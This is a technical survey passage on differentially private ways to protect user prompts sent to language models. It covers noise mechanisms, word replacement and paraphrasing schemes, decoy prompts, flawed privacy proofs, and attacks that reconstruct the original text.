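### Sensitivity and a faulty proof

Methods that add noise to a vector for a whole text need to know its sensitivity, the largest change that a different input can cause. If f turns a text into a vector, its sensitivity is

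Δ = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

over all pairs of inputs. The Laplace mechanism, a standard way to add noise, gives each coordinate a random number with scale Δ/ε. For this mechanism, ‖·‖ must mean the sum of the absolute differences across coordinates, known as the ℓ₁ norm. A neural encoder may have no natural limit on its output, so the client first clips the vector by shortening it to a maximum length C.

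*ADePT* (2021), by Amazon researchers, describes a system of this kind. An encoder turns a sentence into one vector, the system clips the vector and adds Laplace noise, and a decoder writes a new sentence from the result. Habernal showed that the paper's proof of differential privacy is wrong. The proof uses a sensitivity of 2C, the greatest straight-line distance between two points in a sphere of radius C, but sensitivity should be measured here in the ℓ₁ norm, where the greatest distance is 2C√n for vectors with n coordinates.

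The problem already appears in two dimensions. The points (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3) both lie inside the sphere, so clipping doesn't change them. Their ℓ₁ distance is 8C/3, which is more than 2C. A stated ε of 3 would therefore allow the odds between these two inputs to change by a factor of e⁴ instead of e³.

The error grows with the vector's number of dimensions. *ADePT* does not give this number, so Habernal considered typical values from 32 to 1,024, for which the true sensitivity is about 6 to 32 times the stated one. At 1,024 dimensions, a stated ε of 3 would really be 96. Habernal also simulated encoder outputs and found that at 32 dimensions almost every pair could violate the claimed bound.

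Clipping in the ℓ₁ norm or using the correct sensitivity can repair the mechanism. Either repair should reduce utility, since the published results depended on too little noise.

Pre-training caused a second leak, separate from the noise formula. *DP-Rewrite* (2022) found that the system memorised its input data at this stage. *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023) avoided this by pre-training on unrelated public text. Anyone judging a method should therefore check which norm the proof uses and whether the encoder was exposed to private text before noise was added.

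### Limits of word-by-word guarantees

A privacy guarantee can be correctly proved and still give weak protection. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022) point out in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* that word-by-word methods preserve the length of the text. A 15-word prompt can never produce a 20-word output, so the guarantee covers only comparisons between prompts of equal length.

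Metric differential privacy also makes it harder to see that the total privacy loss can grow with the length of the text. The distance between two texts is the sum of the distances between their words, so longer texts tend to be further apart, and the bound loosens while ε stays the same. Mattern and colleagues give the example of two writers, one who puts "today" at the start of a sentence and one who puts it at the end. Adding the same clause to both sentences reveals nothing more about style, but it misaligns more words and increases the distance.

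Replacing words independently also damages grammar. In a test on 1,000 words, Feyisetan and colleagues' mechanism changed the part of speech 17.3% of the time at ε = 8 and 7.8% at ε = 10. It can't change word order or sentence length, both of which may help identify the text's author.

Mattern and colleagues tested how well a classifier could identify who wrote film reviews, first after training on original text and then, in an adaptive attack, after training on altered text. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect classification. The last column shows how well another classifier, also trained on altered text, could tell positive reviews from negative ones.

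| Method | Stated ε | Author, ordinary attack | Author, adaptive attack | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | none | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Noise on GloVe embeddings | 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Noise on GloVe embeddings | 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Noise on Poincaré embeddings | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrasing with GPT-2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

At ε = 10, the GloVe method appears to protect against the ordinary attack but provides almost no protection against the adaptive one. At ε = 6, it provides more protection, but most of the sentiment is lost.

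The last row shows the method Mattern and colleagues propose to address these problems. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to paraphrase, so the output can differ from the input in length and structure. They treat the random choice of each output word as the differentially private step. The total ε still grows with output length. The attacker did slightly better against paraphrasing than against GloVe noise at ε = 6, but the sentiment score was nearly twice as high.

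This protection probably comes from the paraphrasing itself more than from the formal guarantee. Raising the stated ε from 0.05 to 10 moved the adaptive score only from 0.62 to 0.66. The proof also requires the model's word scores to lie between 0 and 1. At the smallest ε, scores in that range would make every word in the vocabulary almost equally likely, yet the measured output was fluent.

Context is another weakness, because the words around a replacement may reveal what it replaced. Meisenbacher and colleagues gave a language model three pairs of original and privatised texts, then asked it to reconstruct others. They first attacked a word-replacement method called SanText. At a per-word ε of 1, GPT-4o mini's reconstructions of mental-health posts had an average similarity of 0.68 to the originals, compared with 0.45 for the privatised posts. (Identical meaning would score 1.)

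Meisenbacher and colleagues also suggest using the attack as a defence, by having a language model rewrite the privatised text before the user releases it. This leaves ε unchanged because it is post-processing. On Yelp reviews at the same setting, rewriting by GPT-4o mini lowered an adaptive attacker's success at naming the author from 82.9% to 68.6%, but raised the text's similarity to the original from 0.42 to 0.62. Rewriting therefore helps hide who wrote a review, but may reveal more of what a prompt is about.

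### A lower bound on the trade-off

A better mechanism might seem able to avoid these losses. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, argue that none can avoid them entirely. They define leakage L as how much more an attacker recovers from the protected prompt than from an unrelated random one. Utility loss U is the drop in performance caused by the protection. Their theorem can be written as

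L/C₁ + U/C₂ ≥ TV(P, R)

P is the distribution of the original prompt's embedding, and R is the distribution of an unrelated prompt's embedding. TV is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the attacker and the task.

The protected distribution, Q, lies somewhere between P and R. If Q is far from R, it leaks information about the prompt. If Q is far from P, it has lost information and utility falls. By the triangle inequality, the two distances add up to at least the distance from P to R, so they can't both be zero unless P and R are the same.

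The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Distances between prompts and distances between their encodings stay within constant factors of each other.
- The attacker's total error over repeated guesses grows at a known rate.
- An attacker recovers more from a protected embedding than from the one used for comparison, by at least a fixed fraction.
- Only a limited share of protected embeddings come within a margin α of the best possible utility.

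Much of the result comes from the last two assumptions, which nearly state that protected prompts still leak information and that protection reduces utility. C₂ is half of α, so if many altered prompts work almost as well as the original, the bound on utility loss becomes very small. C₁ must also be positive for the argument to work. Removing "Maria Keller" from the warfarin question improves privacy without reducing medical accuracy. The theorem allows such gains, but it rules out reducing both leakage and utility loss to zero.

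Zhang and colleagues' experiment adds little support. They used GPT-3.5 to continue 50-token news texts at 24 privacy levels. Utility loss fell as leakage rose, as expected, but the plotted leakage ranged only from 0 to about 0.006. They also didn't use a specialised reconstruction attack, which they suggest would measure leakage better.

### Why values of ε don't compare

A method with a reported ε of 1 does not necessarily offer more privacy than one with a reported ε of 10. In Mattern and colleagues' results, Poincaré noise at ε = 0.5 protected authors far less than GloVe noise at ε = 6. This is partly because the Poincaré version left words outside its vocabulary of about 10,000 unchanged, and the different geometry may explain the rest.

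Two ε values can be compared only if they use the same unit of protection and the same distance. For a 100-token prompt, an ε of 3 per token and an ε of 3 per prompt differ by a factor of 100. In *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT*, Qu, Kong and colleagues (2021) write η instead of ε in the metric definition so that readers don't confuse the two parameters.

Normalisation affects how much protection a given ε provides, even when two papers both use Euclidean distance. Multiplying every embedding by ten puts words ten times as far apart, but the average length of the noise for the same ε stays the same, so the noise changes far fewer words. A useful privacy claim therefore includes the privacy unit, the distance measure, the scale of the embeddings and the total ε for a typical prompt.

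NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines for judging differential privacy claims, partly because vendors' promises are hard to assess without common standards. For text, running competing methods on the same data is safer than comparing their stated privacy values. *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (Meisenbacher, Nandakumar and colleagues, 2024) compares seven word-level methods this way on two language tasks.

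### Protecting a profile instead of words

Many of these difficulties come from treating the word as the unit of protection. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-DP*, protect facts about the user instead. Their setting is an assistant that stores a profile and adds it to each request. The user marks each fact as shared or withheld, and the guarantee compares any two profiles, u and u′, that differ only in withheld facts:

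Pr[M(u; c) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(u′; c) ∈ S]

Here S is any set of possible outputs, and c contains everything treated as public: the request, the shared facts, and the names and sharing settings of all the fields.

The basic mechanism, DP-SLOT, replaces each withheld fact with a category from a fixed public list, such as an occupation group. It scores every category from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the true value, then draws one with probability proportional to exp(εᵢ × score / 2), where εᵢ is the total ε divided by the number of withheld facts that have such a list. It suppresses facts without a list, as well as identifiers such as names.

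A shared fact can reveal a withheld one. Li and colleagues describe a user who shares the occupation "cultural project manager" but withholds a work history of internships in cultural projects. Their second mechanism, DP-BLOCK, looks for such links using only public information and would release the occupation as "Managers". It also samples related categories jointly so that the combination is plausible. Finding the links is an extra safeguard outside the formal guarantee, which doesn't cover what someone can infer from shared facts.

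Li and colleagues tested both mechanisms on 500 requests with total ε from 2 to 8,192. DP-BLOCK kept 89% of shared facts and disclosed at most 35% of withheld ones at every setting. DP-SLOT kept 98% of shared facts but usually disclosed more than DP-BLOCK. Methods that rewrote the whole profile kept at most 18% of shared facts whenever they disclosed no more than DP-BLOCK. For profiles written as ordinary text, a competing method called DP-Fusion gave better results up to ε = 256, but disclosed up to 73% of withheld facts at higher values. At the highest ε values tested, the formal guarantee provides almost no protection, and the low disclosure comes largely from the coarse categories.

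This approach treats the request itself as public, so Maria Keller's device would have to move her name, age and medicine out of the question and into a profile. The device could then withhold "warfarin" and release a drug category instead. But the category is drawn at random and can be wrong. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, at ε = 64, the internships became "Clerical support workers". A wrong job category may only make an answer less personal, but a wrong drug category could lead the model to approve the ibuprofen.

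## Replacing words before the prompt is sent

Word replacement is the option for an API that accepts only text. The server could soon learn a fixed substitution and reverse it, so the client draws each replacement at random. Most methods do this with the exponential mechanism, which DP-SLOT also uses to pick categories for a profile.

### How the client draws a replacement

The client gives every candidate y a score u(x, y) for how well it would replace the original word x. It then outputs y with probability

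Pr[M(x) = y] = exp(ε·u(x, y) / 2Δ) / Σ exp(ε·u(x, y′) / 2Δ)

The sum runs over all candidates y′. The sensitivity of the score, Δ, is the most that a candidate's score can change when the original word changes. The formula divides by 2 because changing the original word can change both the numerator and the sum, each by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), for a combined factor of at most e^ε.

Suppose "warfarin" has only four candidates, with the made-up scores below and Δ = 1.

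| Candidate | Score | Probability at ε = 3 | Probability at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| warfarin | 1.0 | 41% | 69% |
| apixaban | 0.8 | 30% | 25% |
| ibuprofen | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| bicycle | 0.0 | 9% | 0.5% |

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, most of them unsuitable replacements for any given word. Each unsuitable word has a tiny probability of being chosen, but together they are more likely to be chosen than the good candidates. In *Cape*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2025) calculate that with 50,000 candidates and ε = 6, the ten best share less than 8% of the probability. In practice, they found less than 1%.

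### The whole vocabulary or a short list

*Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2021) introduced SanText, which can replace a word with any word in the vocabulary. It replaces word x with word y with probability proportional to exp(−ε·d(x, y)/2), where d is the distance between the two words' embeddings. This satisfies metric differential privacy. Because the client can compute all the probabilities in advance, SanText processed a set of film reviews in about 2 minutes, compared with 117 minutes for Feyisetan and colleagues' noise method.

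*A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2022) introduces CusText, which gives each word its own short list of candidate replacements, 20 by default. CusText works with any measure of similarity and uses the ordinary definition of ε. But its guarantee is meaningful only between words that share candidates, for the reason given in the previous section.

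With short lists, Maria Keller's question might become:

> I'm Anna Fischer, 64, and I take apixaban. Can I take naproxen for my ankle?

With the whole vocabulary and a small ε, it might become:

> I'm harbour Lindgren, eleven, violin I fold gravel. Nor I rent tulip under my senate?

Both examples are invented. The first version is fluent, but it still reveals a blood thinner and a sore joint. The answer to it would probably be useful, since naproxen also raises the risk of bleeding. But if the client had drawn "paracetamol" as the replacement for "ibuprofen", the server might have approved a combination that Maria Keller never asked about.

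Yue and colleagues tested SanText on judging whether film reviews were positive. Accuracy was 51% at ε = 1, no better than guessing, 58% at ε = 2 and 84% at ε = 3, compared with 93% on the original text. When the model rated how similar two clinical sentences were, its correlation with human ratings was 0.04, 0.54 and 0.82 at the same three values of ε, compared with 0.85 without protection. In both tests they trained the model on altered text, which customers of a commercial API usually can't do.

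These gains came largely from changing fewer words. Wu and colleagues used Rouge-L, a score that reaches 100 for identical texts, to measure how much of the wording in the same film reviews stayed the same. CusText+ is a version of CusText that leaves very common words unchanged.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 6 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SanText | 0.9 | 13.4 | 71.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
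| CusText | 14.5 | 17.9 | 22.7 | 47.3 | 81.4 | 99.5 |
| CusText+ | 50.7 | 52.9 | 55.5 | 69.4 | 88.5 | 99.7 |
| Cape, with BERT | 38.4 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 46.9 | 60.2 | 92.0 |

SanText's accuracy jumped between ε = 2 and ε = 3, the same range in which most of the original wording reappeared. At ε = 6, SanText left the text almost unchanged.

CusText changes more words at that setting, but its short lists make the changes easier to undo. On Wikipedia text at ε = 1, the original word was among the ten nearest neighbours of its replacement about 60% of the time. An attacker allowed 20 guesses per word would nearly always guess the original.

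### Using the surrounding words

Embedding distance can also suggest replacements that reverse the meaning. Wu and colleagues give the example of "enjoyable" and "unenjoyable", whose embeddings are close together. Their method, Cape (2025), also considers how well a candidate fits the sentence. A small language model on the client, such as BERT or GPT-2, rates each candidate in context, and the client combines this rating L with the embedding distance:

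u = L^0.5 · exp(−d)

Here the client first limits L to a fixed range and rescales d to lie between 0 and 1. In the paper's tests, using distance alone gave the worst results. Giving too much weight to context also worsened them, because a word can fit the sentence perfectly but mean something else, as when "insulin" replaces "warfarin" in "I take warfarin".

Cape deals with the mass of unsuitable words by grouping candidates into buckets:

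1. Divide the range of scores into 50 intervals of equal width, and put each candidate into the bucket for its score.
2. Choose a bucket with the exponential mechanism, using the average score of its members.
3. Choose a word from that bucket with equal probability.

A bucket with thousands of poor candidates now competes as a single option, so the few good candidates come up much more often.

The buckets weaken the guarantee, though. If ε = 0 and all 50 buckets contain words, the client chooses each bucket equally often. A word alone in its bucket is then chosen 2% of the time, while a word that shares its bucket with 3,000 others is chosen about once in 150,000 draws. The same candidate can be in a small bucket for one original word and a large bucket for another, so the output reveals something about the original even at ε = 0. Wu and colleagues account for this by adding to ε the logarithm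 of the largest ratio between bucket sizes, which is about 8, so a reported ε of 6 becomes about 14.

Cape's client also rates candidates using the original neighbouring words, so changing "warfarin" changes the probabilities at other positions. The per-word ε therefore no longer covers two prompts that differ in one word, as it does with SanText or CusText. In the worst case, the ε values for all positions add up.

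Wu and colleagues tested Cape with ε from 1 to 20 on film reviews, on deciding whether a passage answers a question, and on continuing Wikipedia articles. Cape was about as accurate as CusText on the first two tasks and resisted attack better. It took 0.1 to 0.15 seconds per input after initial set-up.

At a true ε of roughly 14, Cape kept a text overlap of 47, compared with 16 for InferDPT (covered two sections later) and 0.9 for SanText. But Cape leaves 179 common words and 32 punctuation marks unchanged, which raises the overlap even if its replacements are no better. The same exemption probably explains most of the gap between CusText and CusText+ at ε = 1.

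### Giving sensitive words more protection

Common words such as "the" usually reveal little, and randomising them makes the text much harder to use. In Maria Keller's question, Cape's list would exempt seven of the 15 words: "I'm", "and", "I" twice, "can", "for" and "my". The exempted words are unprotected and also reveal the sentence's structure to the server.

SanText+, a variant of SanText, instead uses word frequency to decide which words are sensitive. In Yue and colleagues' tests, it treated the rarest 90% of the vocabulary as sensitive and left each of the other words unchanged with 70% probability. At ε = 1, this raised accuracy on film reviews from 51% to 78%.

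Frequency is a poor guide to sensitivity, however. Yue and colleagues point out that "breast cancer" would count as non-sensitive in text from breast cancer patients. They see this as an advantage over a fixed list of common words, but a server that doesn't already know the user is a patient would learn the diagnosis. The same would happen with "warfarin" in an app for people on blood thinners.

*Risk-Aware Privacy Preservation for LLM Inference* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RapLI, a system that gives more protection to more sensitive words. RapLI detects sensitive items, gives every token a risk label and lets the user correct the labels. Each label has its own ε. The client then draws a replacement from a limited list of similar words, and an added instruction tells the server's model to expect distorted text. Because ε varies by word, the formal guarantee sets a separate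 limit for each pair of tokens.

Liu and colleagues report that methods using the same ε for every word leaked up to 71.74% of sensitive information, even at ε = 0.1. The random draws alone are unlikely to explain this, because with 20 candidates a word stays unchanged only about 5% of the time at that ε. The leak more likely comes from sensitive words that those methods never randomise. RapLI improved protection of sensitive information by an average of 51.68% over methods with similar utility.

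The main example in the RapLI paper is a patient named John, aged 45, who has type 2 diabetes and gets a stomach ache after taking metformin. At ε = 0.1, an existing method replaces "diabetes" with "obesity", "metformin" with "penicillin" and "stomachache" with "nutritionalache". At ε = 8, it leaves "diabetes" and "metformin" unchanged. RapLI changes the name and age, keeps "stomachache" because the user asked it to, and replaces "metformin" with "phenformin".

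Phenformin is also a diabetes drug, so it still reveals the condition. The model might also respond with an urgent warning that doesn't apply to John, because many countries withdrew phenformin decades ago over the risk of a dangerous build-up of lactic acid.

### Words that repeat over a conversation

People often ask follow-up questions. If Maria Keller mentions warfarin in five messages and the client draws a new replacement each time, the five ε values add up. The replacements also make the conversation incoherent, because her medicine seems to change from one message to the next.

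In *DP3* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the client keeps a table of replacements. It draws a replacement when a word first appears and reuses it afterwards, so the total ε depends on the number of different words instead of the number of messages. Like Cape, DP3 scores candidates by embedding distance and context, then draws a bucket of them. It uses half of ε for this draw and half for a second draw that favours the better words in the bucket.

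The stated ε is probably too low. Zheng and colleagues add the two halves but omit the term for bucket size that Wu and colleagues include, even though a word alone in its bucket has the same advantage here. The table also reveals which words repeat. If two positions have different replacements, the server can infer with certainty that the original words differed, and no finite ε bounds that inference.

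Zheng and colleagues tested DP3 on conversations about mathematics, general reasoning and facts mentioned earlier, with ε from 1 to 20 and Qwen3-Max as the remote model. They compared it with "CAPE", citing the 2021 method but describing the 2025 one. At ε = 10, text overlap was 82 for DP3, 77 for Cape (2025) and 74 for SanText. They report that DP3 also gave the best balance of accuracy and resistance to nearest-neighbour attacks.

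The table below gives accuracy on the mathematics and reasoning tasks at ε = 1.

| Method | New replacement each time | Reused replacement |
|---|---|---|
| SanText | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| CusText | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Cape (2025) | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| DP3 | 2.0% | 18.3% |

Reusing replacements helped DP3 far more than the other methods, but SanText was almost as accurate when it used the same table. All of these scores are too low for practical use. Accuracy also fell with every turn, and a bad replacement stays in the table for the rest of the conversation.

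Over a long conversation, the server could count how often each replacement appears and match the counts to ordinary word frequencies, as codebreakers do with simple substitution ciphers. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and also note that the table doesn't link paraphrases, so "warfarin" and "my blood thinner" would get separate replacements.

### Rewriting the whole prompt

DP-Prompt (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) uses a language model on the client to paraphrase the entire text instead of replacing words one by one. *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a document-level method that selects each output token with the exponential mechanism. DP-Prompt resembles Mattern and colleagues' GPT-2 paraphraser but doesn't need a model trained for the task.

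The privacy comes from the way language models normally sample text. At each step, the local model gives every possible next token a score s(y). The client limits the scores to a range of width w, divides them by a temperature T and draws a token with probability proportional to exp(s(y)/T). This is the exponential mechanism with

ε per token = 2w/T

A higher temperature makes the draw more random and lowers ε.

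The guarantee covers any two original prompts, even if they differ in length, because the local model could produce the same paraphrase from either. But ε adds up over the output tokens. With w = 10 and T = 1, a 20-token paraphrase has a total ε of 400. Reducing the total to 3 would require a temperature of about 133, which would make the output almost random because the most likely token would be only 8% more likely than the least likely one.

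At temperatures that produce readable text, the guarantee therefore gives little assurance that any particular word will be hidden. A good paraphrase of Maria Keller's question would probably contain "warfarin", since the question makes little sense without it.

Utility can suffer too. *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested DP-Prompt on multiple-choice business questions answered by GPT-4o. The F1 score fell from 0.90 without protection to 0.50 at a stated ε of 1 and 0.54 at ε = 5.

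### Hiding the prompt among variants

A client can also avoid corrupting the question by sending the true prompt along with fake versions and keeping only the answer to the true one. This costs more, and it works only if the server can't tell which prompt is real.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of private details. Hiding each of three details among ten options takes up to 1,000 prompts. *ConfusionPrompt* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number by splitting the question into smaller ones with fewer details each. In the ideal case, the number of prompts then grows in proportion to the number of details, so this example would take about 30. A local model combines the answers.

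SharedRequest spreads the cost over many users. It separates a prompt into a generic instruction and private attributes. For Maria Keller, the instruction could be "Can someone who takes [drug] take [painkiller] for a sore [joint]?" The protocol adds a third party, the noise sampler:

1. The client encrypts the private attributes so that only the model provider can read them. It sends them to the noise sampler with the generic instruction and some alternative values.
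2. The sampler groups users who ask equivalent questions and combines the alternatives into fake prompts. It uses a small language model to discard implausible combinations.
3. The provider receives a shuffled batch of real and fake prompts, without the users' identities, and answers all of them.
4. The provider masks each answer with a secret from the user, so the sampler can pass it on but can't read it.

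Users who ask the same question can share the fake prompts. This made the service up to 5.6 times cheaper than sending separate fakes for each user, but the saving depends on how often people ask the same thing.

Mai and colleagues compared the methods on the same business questions with GPT-4o. In the "simplified" version, the client shortens the prompt before sending it.

| Method | Stated ε | F1 |
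|---|---|---|
| No protection | none | 0.90 |
| CusText | 1 | 0.47 |
| CusText | 5 | 0.65 |
| CusText+, limited to SharedRequest's alternatives | 1 | 0.69 |
| SharedRequest, simplified | 1 | 0.85 |
| SharedRequest, full prompt | not given | 0.90 |

The fairest comparison for SharedRequest is with CusText+, because both methods hide the private attribute only among the same set of alternatives. SharedRequest's stronger results are unsurprising, since the server receives the correct question.

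The server's operator can still read the generic instruction in full and knows that the true attributes appear somewhere in the batch. If the alternatives for "warfarin" are all blood thinners, mixing them hides the drug but not the condition. The operator may also be able to recognise the fake prompts. A classifier trained to find the genuine ones reached an F1 of about 0.8 when the fakes were random combinations, and at most 0.63 after filtering. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 guessed private attributes up to 10 percentage points more often with SharedRequest than with CusText.

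The noise sampler sees who is asking, the generic instruction and the alternatives. If it shares this with the model provider, the two can link prompts to users. Mai and colleagues suggest that an employer or a specialist privacy company act as the sampler, and offer a version with several samplers that fails only if all of them collude with the provider.

### Recovering the replaced words

Developers often test word replacement with fairly weak attacks, such as nearest-neighbour matching. Another weak attack, the masked-token attack, deletes the replacement word and uses BERT to predict the original from context. Yue and colleagues found that SanText at ε = 16 (with BERT embeddings, which need a larger ε) reduced this attack's success by 20%, with a 4% loss in accuracy. But the attack doesn't use the replacement word, which is the most direct clue to the original.

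Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, combine all the available clues with Bayes' rule. For a replacement y in altered context c, the attacker picks the original word x′ that maximises

Pr(y | x′) · Pr(x′) · Pr(c | x′, y)

The first factor is the chance that the method turns x′ into y, which the attacker can compute because the method is public. The second is how common x′ is in similar text. The third is how well x′ fits the surrounding words, which the client has also altered.

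Suppose the client sends "apixaban" 10% of the time when the original word is "apixaban" and 5% of the time when it is "warfarin". If warfarin is four times as common as apixaban in such questions, then when the server receives "apixaban", the original is twice as likely to have been "warfarin" as "apixaban", even before the attacker looks at the context.

To estimate the second and third factors, Tong and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 sentences from the same source as the private text but with no overlap. The attacker privatises these sentences, then trains BERT to recognise whether a proposed original word fits the altered sentence. To save time, the attacker checks only the ten most likely candidates for each word.

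They attacked CusText+ and SanText+ on film reviews, news, question-answer pairs and Yelp reviews. Against CusText+ on film reviews at ε = 4, the attack recovered 50.3% of sensitive tokens, 46.4% more than InvBert and close to the 52.5% they estimated for an attacker who knew the true word frequencies. Without context, the attack still recovered 47.0%, so most of the leak came from the replacement words and their frequencies. Context mattered more against SanText+, where it raised the estimated limit on recovery by 30.1% at ε = 2.

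The attack needs little data or computing time. With 200 sample sentences, it still recovered 47.3% of tokens from CusText+. Recovering 1,000 tokens took less than 25 minutes on one graphics card, or less than 5 without context. On personal names in Yelp reviews at ε = 1, the estimated limit on the success rate with context was nearly twice the rate InvBert achieved.

These results are consistent with the formal guarantee. An ε of 4 allows the odds between two words to change by a factor of 55, which is enough for a good guess when there are only 20 candidates. But the results cast doubt on privacy scores from weaker attacks. On news text at ε = 1, nearest-neighbour matching recovered less than 9% of tokens, about a third of the share InvBert recovered. Both Wu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues relied on nearest-neighbour and BERT-based attacks, so their methods, Cape (2025) and DP3,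 may be easier to reverse than their scores suggest. DeepInvert, a later attack covered in the section on testing defences, also targets SanText and CusText.

Defenders have made guessing harder in three ways. Cape draws replacements from the whole vocabulary so that an attacker can't narrow the search to 20 words. The RanText component of InferDPT varies the candidate list at random, and RapLI adds more randomness to the words that would do most harm if recovered. An attacker who knows the new probabilities can still put them into the same formula.

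Batan Arachchige and colleagues try to benefit from the server's use of context. Their client applies randomised response to each character, choosing among 94 printable symbols, and the server's language model repairs the text before answering. The model can usually restore a common word from its remaining letters and the sentence around it, but it has much more trouble with a rare name. In their example, "Harlan" became "W_rlan", which the model reconstructed as "Halld".

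At ε = 5 per character, each character has about a 61% chance of staying the same, so the six letters of "Keller" would all stay the same about 5% of the time. In tests on medical records and company emails, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B restored personal identifiers at close to the rate expected for random strings. They restored ordinary words much more often. A drug name is easier to restore than a surname, especially next to "I take" and "ibuprofen", so this method would probably protect Maria Keller's name better than her prescription.

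## Adding noise to embeddings and hidden states

If the server accepts vectors, the client can send a noisy vector as it is instead of converting it back into a word. This preserves more detail for the server's model, but also for an attacker. Methods with a formal guarantee generally follow four steps:

1. Run the text through the client's part of the model to get token embeddings, hidden states or a pooled embedding.
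2. Scale or clip the result so that it stays within a fixed bound.
3. Draw random noise whose size depends on that bound and on ε.
4. Add the noise and send the sum.

### Why the bound matters

Without a bound like the clipping in *ADePT*, no fixed amount of noise is guaranteed to hide a change of prompt. Metric differential privacy doesn't need such a bound. Two methods show how much the client's way of setting the bound matters.

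Lyu, He and Li (2020), in *Differentially Private Representation for NLP*, introduced DPNR, which turns a text into a single vector of k numbers and rescales each one:

x̃ᵢ = (xᵢ − min x) / (max x − min x)

The smallest number becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The client then adds independent Laplace noise to each number, with density

p(r) = (1/2b) · exp(−|r|/b), where b = Δ/ε

DPNR sets Δ to 1, the most that a single number can change. But the Laplace mechanism needs the ℓ₁ sensitivity of the whole vector. Two vectors of k numbers scaled this way can differ by 1 in every position, so Δ should be k, and noise set with Δ = 1 guarantees only kε for the vector. With 768 numbers, as in BERT, a stated ε of 1 becomes 768. This resembles the mistake in *ADePT*. Changing one word probably moves most of the numbers by much less than 1, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case.

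DPNR also deletes a random share μ of the words before encoding the text. The guarantee compares texts that differ in one word, and deleting that word removes the difference, so ε falls to

ε′ = ln[(1 − μ)e^ε + μ]

Deleting half the words lowers an ε of 1 to 0.62 but an ε of 10 only to 9.3, so deletion can't make up for a sensitivity that is hundreds of times too small.

Du, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *DP-Forward*, instead scale all the hidden states together. They treat them as one matrix H, with a row for each token, and give it a fixed overall length C:

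H̃ = C · H / ‖H‖

Here ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Any two scaled matrices are at most 2C apart, whatever the prompts were, so the sensitivity S is at most 2C. The classical Gaussian mechanism then adds independent normal noise to every entry, with mean 0 and variance

σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) · S² / ε²

Gaussian noise gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a small extra probability δ:

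Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O] + δ

for every set of outputs O.

| | DPNR | DP-Forward |
|---|---|---|
| What the client scales | Each number in one vector, to between 0 and 1 | The whole matrix, to length C |
| Noise | Laplace | Gaussian |
| Sensitivity in the noise formula | 1 | Up to 2C |
| True worst case | k | 2C |
| Prompts the guarantee compares | Those that differ in one word | Any two |

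DP-Forward's guarantee is much stronger, provided the client pads prompts to the same number of tokens, but it requires a lot of noise. With C = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise's standard deviation σ is about 9.7, so two matrices as far apart as the scaling allows would differ by only a fifth of σ.

Du and colleagues reduce the noise by replacing the classical formula, which adds more than necessary, with an exact condition. They also consider varying the noise by direction, but their guarantee depends only on the direction with the least noise, so equal noise in every direction may already be the best choice.

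They fine-tuned BERT on noisy input for three language tasks. At what they call a moderate privacy level, accuracy was almost as high as without protection. The noise reduced the average success rate of embedding inversion attacks by up to 88 percentage points, and of attacks that infer sensitive attributes by up to 41. With the noise, the attribute attack did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

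### Where to add the noise

Adding noise to token embeddings requires the least computation from the client, which only looks up rows in a table. For a pooled embedding, the client must run the whole encoder, and for hidden states, only part of it. Du and colleagues got their best results when they added noise in deeper layers. For the first few layers, they weakened the privacy guarantee to cover only single tokens to improve accuracy.

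Qu and colleagues tried adding noise to pooled embeddings, token embeddings, and words. For pooled embeddings, even the smallest amount of noise they tested lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. They kept the client's encoder fixed because training it would have exposed users' raw text to the server. DPNR trains its encoder on raw text, so its results aren't comparable with theirs.

The token embedding method adds noise using the metric noise recipe, where a larger privacy parameter η means less noise. The word method adds the same noise and then replaces each noisy vector with the nearest token. The table shows results on judging whether film reviews were positive, where BERT scored 92.9% without noise and guessing would score about 50%. "Adapted" means BERT had further training on noisy text.

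| η | Tokens recovered by nearest neighbour | Accuracy, noisy vectors | Accuracy, noisy vectors, adapted | Accuracy, nearest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% | 49.2% |
| 75 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 60.9% | 59.1% |
| 100 | 34.0% | 53.0% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| 125 | 63.5% | 56.1% | 78.1% | 83.6% |
| 150 | 85.0% | 56.7% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| 175 | 95.1% | 59.8% | 86.9% | 91.5% |

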